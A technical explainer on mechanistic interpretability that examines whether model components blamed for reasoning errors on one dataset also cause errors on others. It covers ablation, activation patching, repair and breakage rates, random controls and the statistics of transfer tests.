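# Do the model components blamed for reasoning errors on one dataset cause errors on others?

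## How an error is traced to a part of the model

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one of the likely tokens is added to the output. When a model gets a sum wrong, there is usually a step at which the wrong digit had a higher probability than the right one. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal calculations of neural networks, has methods for finding which parts of the network produced that difference. A component is any part that an experimenter can alter separately from the rest. An attribution is a score for how much a component contributed to a given output, in this case a wrong answer.

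Researchers are interested in such scores partly for practical reasons. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, found that switching off a single component could often restore the right token where an open model had erred. But researchers compute attributions on particular prompts, and a model in use receives different ones. Experiments are needed to test whether the components that cause errors on one dataset also cause errors on another, and those experiments depend on what the components are and what the score measures.

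### The residual stream and the parts that add to it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. It computes an output and adds that output to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the running total as a residual stream, a channel that does no processing of its own and through which all the layers communicate. At one token position, layer $l$ does this:

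$$h_{l+1} = h_l + (a_{l,1} + a_{l,2} + \dots + a_{l,H}) + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the stream as it enters the layer, $a_{l,1}$ to $a_{l,H}$ are the outputs of the layer's $H$ attention heads, and $m_l$ is the output of its MLP block. The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalization. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

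Attention heads move information between positions. At the end of "12 − 5 =", for example, a head can bring in information from the position of the "12". An MLP block processes each position separately. Elhage and colleagues developed their account on toy models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, which they found much harder to analyse. The additive description also holds for full-size models, and later work on errors relies on it.

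Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can delete one term and run the rest of the computation. Deleting a term also changes the later terms, because every later block takes the altered stream as its input. A head in an early layer may therefore determine the answer through its effect on later heads, even if it adds nothing directly to the final logits.

### Neurons and learned features

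Heads and whole MLP blocks are coarse units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies models with between 234 and 1,188 of these units and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers inside an MLP block, after the nonlinear step and before the matrix that produces the block's output. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to that output, scaled by how active the neuron is, so the MLP term $m_l$ is a sum of thousands of smaller terms.

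Many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, called superposition, which is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. This led researchers to train small auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activity in other units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a vector of the model's activity from features. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes the transcoder as a wider, sparsely active stand-in for the layer.

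A stand-in only approximates what it replaces. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. An attribution to a feature therefore primarily describes the replacement and may not hold for the original model, so they checked their attributions by perturbing the original. Recent work has also weakened the case against using plain neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B reproduce nearly all of its behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. A set of components that together carry out a behaviour is called a circuit.

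### Removing a component

The simplest test of a component is ablation: remove its contribution and observe what changes. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. For a prompt $x$, a component $c$ and a token $t$, the effect of the component is

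$$E_c(t) = p(t \mid x) - p(t \mid x,\ c\ \text{removed})$$

that is, the probability of the token in the normal run minus its probability with the component removed. A positive value means that the component supports the token. A negative value means that the component works against it.

In an invented example, a model has written "12 − 5 =" and the next token should be 7. The model gives 7 a probability of 0.35 and 8 a probability of 0.55, so it writes 8. An experimenter removes three attention heads, one at a time.

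| Head removed | Probability of 7 (right) | Probability of 8 (wrong) | Effect on 7 | Effect on 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.55 | – | – |
| A | 0.65 | 0.25 | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.04 | +0.32 | +0.51 |

Head B supports the correct answer, 7. Head A supports the wrong answer, 8, and without it the model writes 7. Head A is therefore an error head, meaning that removing it makes the correct answer more likely where the model had erred. Head C has the largest effect on the wrong token, but removing it makes both answers much less likely, presumably because the model needs it to produce any sensible digit. Anyone who ranked the heads only by their support for the 8 would switch off C instead of A. Li and colleagues found a few heads like C in the early layers of real models. Removing them drove the probability of the model's original prediction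 close to zero whether that prediction was right or wrong, and the researchers set them aside before looking for heads specific to errors.

Probabilities are easy to read, but they distort the size of a component's effect. Components add to logits, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They prefer to measure the logit difference, which is the correct token's logit minus the wrong token's. The choice of measure matters when comparing datasets, because a head that raises the logit difference by the same amount on two datasets will appear weaker, when measured by probability, on the one where the model is already nearly certain.

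A component can also matter even when removing it has little effect. Some models contain backup heads, which do little in a normal run but take over much of another head's function when that head is removed. In one 2023 study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) identified six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that together promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of the six has almost no effect, but removing several disrupts the prediction. A search that removes components one at a time can miss such a group.

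### Swapping activity between two runs

Ablation removes everything a component contributes, including what is unrelated to the error. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces a component's activity in one run with its activity from another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure with three runs. The experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activity, runs it on "The Colosseum is in", then repeats the second run with one component's activity replaced by its stored activity from the first. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Patching components that only encode that the sentence is English, or that the answer is a city, does not shift the answer, since both prompts share those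 properties.

Copying a component's activity from a good run into a bad one shows whether that component is enough to restore the behaviour, and copying from a bad run into a good one shows whether the behaviour depends on it. The two tests can give different results. If either of two attention heads can produce the behaviour alone, spoiling one changes nothing, but restoring either one brings the answer back.

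Patching results also depend on how the two prompts differ. Zhang and Nanda worked on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". The circuit for this task, known from earlier work, contains three heads that copy the right name to the output. Patching missed most of these heads when Zhang and Nanda altered the second "John", but almost every variant of the method found all three when they altered the two names in the first sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that patching results hold for the prompt distribution used to obtain them (its range of wordings, formats and difficulties) and are not evidence about the model outside it.

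### From a wrong solution to a wrong token

The formula for an effect applies to one token at one position. A model that reasons in writing may produce hundreds of tokens before its final answer, and measuring effects at the final answer often misses the source of the error. Suppose the model writes "12 − 5 = 8" and then "8 × 2 = 16", where the right result is 14. The multiplication is correct, so an attribution computed at the "16" would give high scores to the heads that multiply properly and miss whatever went wrong in the subtraction.

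Li and colleagues therefore break a solution into steps. The probability of a fully correct solution is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct given the steps before it, so a failure begins at a particular step. They analyse the position of the first error. This worked well on their tasks partly because the mistakes were repetitive. In one task, where the model must track a state through 50 actions, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling a wrong name.

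Tracing an error is harder on ordinary benchmarks. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four language models propose the earliest token at which a failed answer went wrong, and people checked the proposals. They then looked for an alternative token in the same place that led to a correct solution. They also required a logit difference of more than 1 between the two tokens, so that the model clearly favoured the wrong one. Only some failures met these conditions: 17.0% on GAIA2 (tasks for AI agents), 19.6% on EvalPlus (coding), 20.8% on IFEval (following instructions) and 40.7% on MATH. Even on MATH, the attributions did not explain many of the failures that qualified. Tan and colleagues analysed whole layer states, and they think that tracing individual neurons might do better. They leave mistakes that build up over several steps to future work.

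An attribution for "the errors on a dataset" typically covers the errors that have a clear starting point. If another dataset has fewer such errors, the components may play the same role in them and still account for only a small share of that dataset's errors.

### What it means for an attribution to transfer

The source task is the dataset on which researchers identified the components, and the target task is the one on which they then test them. The statement that an attribution transfers can mean any of the following:

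- **Ranking:** the components that score highly on the source task also score highly on the target task.
- **Effect:** removing those components changes the probabilities of right and wrong answers on the target task in the same direction, and by a similar amount.
- **Repair:** a fix that uses those components corrects errors on the target task without spoiling too many right answers.

When components are ranked by the size of their effect, one can rank near the top on two tasks even if it causes errors on one and prevents them on the other. For example, a head that copies the most recent number in the text might cause errors in subtraction but help when the correct answer is the last total. Many rankings are also estimates, because removing hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one is too slow, so researchers use approximations based on gradients. Li and Subramani compared two of these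 approximations. Of all the heads and MLP blocks that either method selected for the same task, only 23% were selected by both. When a single method was applied to two different tasks, the overlap was 56%. High agreement between tasks may therefore be partly due to the method. On their Boolean logic task, much the same components ranked highly from one example to the next, yet removing them reduced accuracy only slightly more than removing random components of the same number and type.

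Removing a component can have the same effect on two tasks but correct the answer on only one. Removing a head may raise the probability of the right token from 0.35 to 0.65 on the source task, which changes the answer, and from 0.05 to 0.35 on the target task, where a wrong token at 0.60 still wins. Experimenters also usually measure effects on prompts they know the model got wrong. A deployed fix must either be applied to every prompt, including those the model would have answered correctly, or rely on some way of predicting when it is needed. In Li and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fix based on guesses about where the errors were achieved about a third of the gain of one based on their known locations. A fix that changes the model's weights, instead of switching a component off, also requires knowing where to edit them. Li and Subramani cite a 2023 paper by Peter Hase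 and colleagues in which finding the site of a behaviour did not straightforwardly show where to edit it.

A target task can differ from the original in its wording or in the calculation it requires. New wording changes the tokens, their order or the layout but keeps the problem and its right answer. The model still needs to do the same calculation, so if the attribution fails, it probably captured a response to the original phrasing. That would make it unreliable for almost any use, since users do not write in templates. If the task requires a different calculation, a failure is weaker evidence against the attribution, because the model may be making other mistakes.

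Success on a new task is also harder to interpret. The same faulty mechanism may serve both tasks, or the component may just be one that every task depends on, like head C in the example. Shilov and colleagues found one shared mechanism, a group of 42 neurons that supports explicit multiplication, prime factorization and the conversion of kilometres to miles. But a component that affects errors across subjects may not affect them across question formats. A head that responds to the layout of a multiple-choice question could cause errors in both history and chemistry, and have no effect on either once someone rewrites the questions as plain sentences.

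## How to measure whether an attribution transfers

A transfer test uses one model and at least two datasets. The model must stay the same because "head 5 in layer 12" identifies a component only within one trained network. Trott explains in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. There is little reason to expect head 5 to do the same job in a second model, even one with the same design trained from different random weights.

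### Fixing the choice on the source task

The experimenter first divides the source task's questions into a discovery set, for choosing components, and a held-out set, for checking them. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, made this split before computing any effects. Huang tested GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, on continuing a repeated sequence of four words. Huang removed each head in turn on the 100 discovery examples, chose the five whose removal most reduced the log-probability of the right word, and measured those five on the 100 held-out examples.

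Huang also found a coding mistake that can ruin such a test, and it came from an existing program. An attention block mixes the outputs of its heads in a single matrix before adding the result to the residual stream, so code that zeroes a head-sized slice after the mixing removes a little of every head's output. None of the five heads that the faulty code ranked highest were in the correct top five.

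The experimenter then writes down the chosen components, the intervention, the token positions where it applies, the decoding settings and the rule for marking answers. These must stay fixed once work on the target task begins. On that task, the experimenter runs the unaltered model, marks its answers, and keeps all the failures and successes or a random sample of each. The experimenter also records the exact prompts, because failures can depend on small details. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, found 32 reworded questions that Qwen3-32B got wrong in at least one of four answer orders. It got 28 of them wrong in only one order.

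That study is a good example of testing in this order. Hu and colleagues studied why a harmless rewording can make the model answer a logic question wrongly. Their intervention took the output of one attention block on the rewording and shifted it to match the block's output on the original question. They first chose a block by its average effect over all rewordings, but on held-out questions they could not distinguish its effect from zero. They then looked at the failures alone, which suggested a different rule for choosing the block. They froze this rule before collecting rewordings of 250 new questions, and the model failed 27 times on those rewordings. The intervention repaired 13 of these failures, while 108 random interventions of the same size repaired none.

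The result shows transfer to new questions and to other kinds of rewording within one dataset, but not a general benefit, because the average effect over all the new rewordings was again indistinguishable from zero. The intervention also needs the model's activity on the original question, which a deployed system would not have.

### Overlap between top-ranked components

The simplest measure compares the components that rank highest on each task. If $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the two sets, their Jaccard index is

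$$J(S_A, S_B) = \frac{|S_A \cap S_B|}{|S_A \cup S_B|}$$

or the number of components in both sets divided by the number in either. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The values in between mean little until the experimenter knows what overlap chance would produce, and what overlap two analyses of the same task would produce.

The chance level for the overlap between two sets of components has to reflect their mix of heads and MLP blocks. Two random sets of $k$ components out of $N$ have a Jaccard index of about $k/(2N-k)$. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model that Li and Subramani studied, has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so two random sets of 23 components would have an index of about 0.05. But in the Gemma models, MLP blocks made up at least 93.5% of each circuit found by one of their two attribution methods. Two random sets of 23 drawn only from the 26 MLP blocks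 would have an index of about 0.79, even if the tasks were unrelated.

The upper limit can be well below 1. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled a task's examples 100 times and searched for its circuit each time. The index between circuits for the same task averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. It was about 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts instead. They tentatively suggest 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Unless the index under resampling is known for the source task, an index of 0.5 between two tasks could come from different mechanisms or just from a noisy search.

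Some searches are much less noisy. In Huang's experiment, the rankings of all 144 heads on two halves of the data had a correlation of 0.974. Huang removed each head and measured the result on a very regular task, whereas Méloux and colleagues mostly used gradient-based estimates for the connections between components. They also computed some effects exactly in GPT-2 small, where the exact effect of a typical connection varied from input to input by about half its average size, while the estimates often varied by more than their average. Measuring effects directly is therefore worth the extra computation when there are few enough components.

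### Repair and breakage for every pair of tasks

Overlap says nothing about answers, so the main test is to intervene. The repair rate is the share of originally wrong answers that the intervention makes right, and the breakage rate is the share of originally right answers that it makes wrong. For components chosen on task A and tested on task B,

$$R_{A \to B} = \frac{\text{failures on B repaired}}{\text{failures on B tested}} \qquad K_{A \to B} = \frac{\text{successes on B broken}}{\text{successes on B tested}}$$

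With several tasks, these rates form a matrix with a row for each task that supplied components and a column for each task used to test them. The diagonal shows how well each task's components work on new questions from the same task. Both directions matter for each pair of tasks, since A's components may repair B's errors even if B's components do not repair A's errors.

Published studies often report only part of the matrix. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives one row, for heads that help a model recognise the task from the examples in its prompt. The researchers chose the top 3% of these heads on SST-2, a sentiment dataset, and ablated them on six other datasets. In three Llama models, accuracy fell to near zero on RTE, CB and MR, and fell less on TREC and SNLI. In Yi-34B, the ablation had a large effect on SNLI instead of MR. These heads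 support right answers, so the row shows where removing them harms performance, and the results depend on the model as well as the datasets.

Different kinds of error may need separate matrices. *CRAFT* (2026) traced failures in medical vision-language models to two groups of heads. Intervening on the group it calls "arbitration heads" helped consistently across datasets. The effects of the other group, "brake heads", which influence whether a model declines to answer, varied widely between datasets. Averaging over both groups would have hidden this difference.

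Repairs and breakages should also be counted separately. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) tested code models on 1,000 tokens they had predicted correctly and 1,000 they had got wrong. Zeroing a few selected heads produced a net gain of up to 271 correct predictions on end-of-line prediction. That could mean 300 repairs and 29 breakages, or 600 repairs and 329 breakages. The test also used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, whereas a model in use is usually right more often than wrong, so both rates are needed to calculate whether the repairs would outnumber the breakages in deployment. Zeroing too many heads (between 100 and 400 in the cases described) broke every correct prediction and repaired none of the wrong ones.

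### Subtracting what random components do

Switching off almost any component changes some answers, and a few of those changes correct errors. A matched random control measures this effect by applying the same intervention to randomly chosen components of the same number and kind. The effect can also depend on the layer. Four of Huang's five heads were in the first two layers, so Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five from the whole model and another 1,000 that matched the chosen set's number of heads in each layer. On held-out examples, removing a chosen head lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for the random sets and 0.051 for the layer-matched ones.

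If $k$ of $B$ random sets do at least as well as the chosen one, the p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$. None of Huang's 1,000 random sets did, which gives a p-value of 0.001. With 19 random sets, the p-value cannot go below 0.05. Huang needed no extra runs for the controls because the effect of a set was the average of its heads' separate effects. But when a fix switches off several heads together, their joint effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects, so measuring repair rates requires a separate run for each random set.

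The control also matters for interpreting an effect on a second task. Huang tested the five copying heads on simple addition and found that removing them also lowered the log-probability of the correct sum, by about 0.27. Removing them affected copying more than addition, but the difference was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker still in a rerun with 500 examples per task (p = 0.274). The specificity gap is a similar comparison for whole circuits.

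Some target tasks are harder to repair than others, whichever components the experimenter chooses. The transfer ratio allows for this by comparing A's components with the target's own:

$$T_{A \to B} = \frac{R_{A \to B} - R_{\text{random} \to B}}{R_{B \to B} - R_{\text{random} \to B}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that A's components repair as many of B's errors as B's own components do, and 0 means that they repair no more than random components do. If B's own components repair barely more of its errors than random ones do, the experiment has found no repair on B that could have transferred. The denominator is then close to zero, and the ratio is meaningless.

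### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter chooses a set of heads on task A and a set of the same size on task B, then tests both sets on new questions. Each task has 200 failures.

| Heads chosen on | Tested on | Repaired | Repaired by random heads | Corrected rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 60 (30%) | 10 (5%) | 25 points | 3.6 points |
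| A | B | 25 (12.5%) | 20 (10%) | 2.5 points | 3.2 points |
| B | B | 50 (25%) | 20 (10%) | 15 points | 3.7 points |

The transfer ratio is 2.5 / 15, or about 0.17. Someone might conclude that a sixth of the effect transfers, but the standard errors do not support that. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas. A proportion $p$ measured on $n$ questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the standard error of a difference between two independent proportions is the square root of the sum of their squares. For A's heads on B,

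$$\sqrt{\frac{0.125 \times 0.875}{200} + \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{200}} \approx 0.032$$

The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −3.7 to 8.7 points, which includes zero. The interval for the ratio is roughly −0.2 to 0.6.

Testing more random sets would make the control more precise, but the comparison would still be inconclusive. Even if the random rate were known to be exactly 10%, 25 repairs out of 200 are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 18%, a range that includes 10%.

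A paired analysis is usually more precise. Both sets of heads were tested on the same 200 failures, so the experimenter can set aside the failures on which they had the same result. Suppose A's heads alone repaired 15 failures, the random heads alone repaired 10, and both sets repaired another 10. The standard error drops to 2.5 points. An exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.42, which is the probability that 25 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 10. Even in the most favourable case, where A's heads repaired everything the random heads did and five more, the p-value would be 0.06.

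This does not prove that nothing transfers, because a non-significant result from a small sample is not evidence that two conditions are alike. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical AI agents, reports the counts behind its McNemar tests for this reason. The example does show that A's heads are worse on B than B's own heads, by 12.5 points with an interval from 5 to 20. Detecting a true effect of 2.5 points with 80% probability would take about 2,500 failures without pairing.

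### Failures that disappear on a rerun

These calculations assume that a failure would recur without an intervention, but often it would not. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) ran GPT-5.1 four times on 200 questions about a scientific simulator, and the model answered 118 of them correctly in some runs and wrongly in others.

Greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, does not make outputs fully reproducible. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change a result, and that order depends on the hardware and on the batch size, the number of prompts processed together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model takes, and the rest of the solution may then differ. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of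 GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Across these combinations, one 7B reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points with a common 16-bit number format, but did not vary with 32-bit numbers. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that switching between two 16-bit formats changed the output on 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark, though a changed output can still contain the same answer.

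An experimenter who collects failures from a single run will overstate how many the intervention repairs, because a second attempt would have corrected some of them anyway. Collecting successes from a single run likewise overstates how many the intervention breaks. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) gave models feedback on their reasoning and corrected 48.7% of the wrong answers it had flagged. It had no retry without feedback, and the paper notes that the overall gain therefore includes any benefit of trying again. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) measured that benefit by rerunning 30 failed problems with five random seeds and an unchanged prompt. The model corrected 16% of them, while the change being tested raised the rate by 54 percentage points.

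A matched random control largely removes this bias if it uses the same hardware and settings, because reruns raise the random components' repair rate just as much. Another option is to keep only the questions that the model gets wrong in several runs, though the repair rate then covers only persistent errors. For single-token answers, Miller recommends using the token's probability directly, which avoids sampling randomness.

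### Counting the same evidence twice

Statisticians call it double dipping when researchers use the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces warnings about the practice back to the 1940s. In a hypothetical model with 1,000 heads, no head has any particular connection to errors, and removing any one of them has a 10% chance of repairing each failure. On 50 failures, the average head repairs 5. If the heads' results are independent, the best head will usually repair at least 12, or 24%, by luck. On new failures, that head's expected repair rate is still 10%.

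If those new failures come from another dataset, the drop looks like a failure to transfer, even though the lost effect was due to chance. *The random analyst* (2026) explains that independent data solve the problem because the lucky fluctuations that led to the choice do not affect the final measurement. The target's own components should also be chosen and tested on separate failures. Using the same failures for both inflates the denominator of the transfer ratio and makes transfer look worse than it is.

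Repeated prompts create a different kind of double counting. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) reports that an intervention repaired a number-comparison bug in 100% of cases, with n = 1,000. The strength of this as evidence for transfer depends on how many different comparisons those cases contain. Running one prompt 1,000 times measures the result on that prompt very precisely but still provides only one example of the task.

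Paraphrases and translations of the same problem are also partly repeats, so treating them as independent understates the standard error. For MGSM, a benchmark of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, Miller found a standard error of 0.86 points when treating the 2,500 questions as independent and 1.62 when grouping the translations of each problem. In the worked example, if B's 200 failures were five wordings each of 40 problems, and the wordings always succeeded or failed together, the standard error of the 12.5% repair rate would rise from 2.3 to 5.2 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, together with all their paraphrases. Hu and colleagues did the same, and they did not treat their 108 random interventions as independent, since there were four for each of the 27 failures.

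### Targets with few errors

A good model makes few errors, so even a large dataset may yield only a small sample of failures. Hu and colleagues found 27 failures in 621 rewordings. At that rate, collecting 200 failures would take about 4,600 rewordings. They had decided in advance to be cautious about any type of rewording with fewer than 20 failed questions, and their three types had only 6, 10 and 11.

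The usual confidence intervals are unreliable for samples this small. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so even less often. If every answer is right or every answer is wrong, the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For Hu and colleagues' 13 repairs out of 27, a Wilson interval runs from 31% to 66%, and it would be wider if it accounted for several failures coming from the same question. For zero repairs out of 27, it runs from 0% to 12%.

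Continuous measures use more of the information in a small sample. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, but the log-probability of the right answer could still fall. In repair experiments, reporting the change in logit difference alongside the repair rate distinguishes a component with no effect on the target from one whose effect is too weak to change the answer.

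### Ablations that put the model in unfamiliar states

Setting a component to zero can give the later layers an input unlike anything they received in training. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, which removes information the component was carrying, from spoofing, which inserts a misleading value that may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or respond in a way it otherwise never would. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement value that did the least damage. On a task of completing sentences with the right name, this value did 11.1% as much damage as zero for the median component, and 33.0% as much as its average value. Since all three replacements delete the same information, most of the apparent importance under zero ablation came from spoofing.

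Spoofing complicates a transfer test because the same replacement may be harmless on one dataset and disruptive on another. Breakage could then be high on the target dataset even though the component's role had not changed. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends either mean ablation or substituting the component's activity from another prompt, because both keep the model closer to its usual states. Mean ablation removes what varies between the prompts in a dataset and preserves what they have in common.

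The experimenter must therefore decide which dataset supplies the average. If task A consists of multiple-choice questions and task B of plain sentences, an average from A may insert a trace of the multiple-choice format into every prompt from B. An average from B avoids this, so it is a fairer test of what the component does on B. But a fix built on A and deployed without data from B would have to use A's average, so the experimenter should measure the fix's repair and breakage rates with that average.

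## Choosing which components to test: heads, neurons or features

A transfer test on the same model and datasets can give different results for attention heads, MLP blocks, neurons and features. A model has only a few dozen MLP blocks, and most tasks depend on nearly all of them, so an attribution to MLP blocks will usually appear to transfer. The same model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and two tasks seldom depend on the same ones. An experimenter therefore needs to know how much overlap the choice of unit alone would produce.

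### Attention heads in two tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) made an early case for transfer in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, which compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, the name task that Zhang and Nanda used, the model must complete a sentence about two people with the name that has occurred only once. The second, Colored Objects, gives a solved example, then lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. The model always preferred the right name on the first task but answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly.

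They traced both tasks with path patching, a form of activation patching in which a swapped head can affect only the later components the experimenter selects. On the name task, early heads detect the repeated name, inhibition heads steer attention away from it, and mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. On the colour task, early heads detect the second mention of the object in the question, three "content gatherer" heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, and mover heads copy a colour. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits combined, 25 (78%) appear in both.

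This comparison also helped explain the errors. The model always answered with one of the three listed colours, so the mover heads were copying colours, but often the wrong one. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over right and wrong colours alike. Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads to attend only to the two wrong colours. They did the same to a "negative mover" head, which makes any token it attends to less likely. Accuracy on their 1,000 questions rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes, so the repair rate was about 87% and the breakage rate was zero. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover raised it to 78.1%.

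Nobody could use this repair in practice, because it requires knowing which colours are wrong, but it is good evidence about the cause. After the change to the inhibition heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. The repair also shows that the inhibition heads caused mistakes mainly by failing to help, a kind of error that ablation can miss. Replacing their activity with activity from another prompt improved the logit difference by only 1 to 3%, so a search for error heads that removed one head at a time would probably have missed them.

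Another source of errors was mover head 15 in layer 19. It was too active when "brown" was among the colours, and to a lesser extent "orange", and it even promoted "brown" when the word appeared only in the solved example. Merullo and colleagues attribute a large portion of the errors to this head. But it also helps to copy the right name on the name task and the right city on a task about capitals, and it contributed much more to correct colours once the inhibition heads were working. A researcher who ran attribution on questions full of brown objects would label it an error head. The fault would not appear on prompts without colours, where switching the head off would remove useful copying.

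The large overlap did not extend to every task or model. A circuit for choosing a plausible end year for an event had 18 components, of which three belonged to the name circuit and four to the colour circuit. The capitals circuit had 16, of which four belonged to both. In GPT-2 Large, a larger model, five of the ten most important heads for names were also among the top ten for colours. In GPT-2 XL, none were, although five of its ten name heads had the same kind of function in the colour task. A fix tied to particular heads could therefore fail on a second task even if the model uses similar steps for both.

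The 78% figure also covers only attention heads, since path patching between heads left out the MLP blocks. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, included them when comparing ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their circuits consisted of connections between components, and the median Jaccard index between two tasks was 0.11. The name task, Colored Objects and a task about which box holds which object averaged 0.27, so they still had more in common than most. Every MLP block appeared in every circuit.

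### Circuits of heads and MLP blocks

If all tasks need a component, we learn little about either of two tasks by finding it in both their circuits. Li and Subramani tested for this by ablating each task's circuit and measuring accuracy on every task. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and two sets of science questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. They studied base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B.

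For each of 1,000 examples per task, they listed the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit was the set of units on at least half of these lists. Reuse is the average share of an example's list that the circuit covers, so it is high when the same units matter across examples. They then set each circuit's units to zero and measured accuracy on 200 separate questions per task.

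The specificity gap is how much more a task suffers from the loss of its own circuit than from the loss of other tasks' circuits. If $D_{B \to A}$ is the fall in accuracy on task A, in percentage points, after ablating task B's circuit, then with $n$ tasks the gap for task A is

$$G_A = D_{A \to A} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} D_{B \to A}$$

Suppose that ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and that ablating one of the other five circuits lowers it by 58 points on average. With a gap of only 2 points, the "addition circuit" is barely more important to addition than the other circuits are on average.

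Li and Subramani scored units with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and repeated the ablations with averages in place of zeros.

| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse across examples | Mean specificity gap, zero ablation | Mean specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
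| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The same heads and MLP blocks mattered across a task's examples, but ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. The 5.4-point gap under RelP came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which had gaps of 13 and 14 points. The other three models had gaps between −1 and 1.

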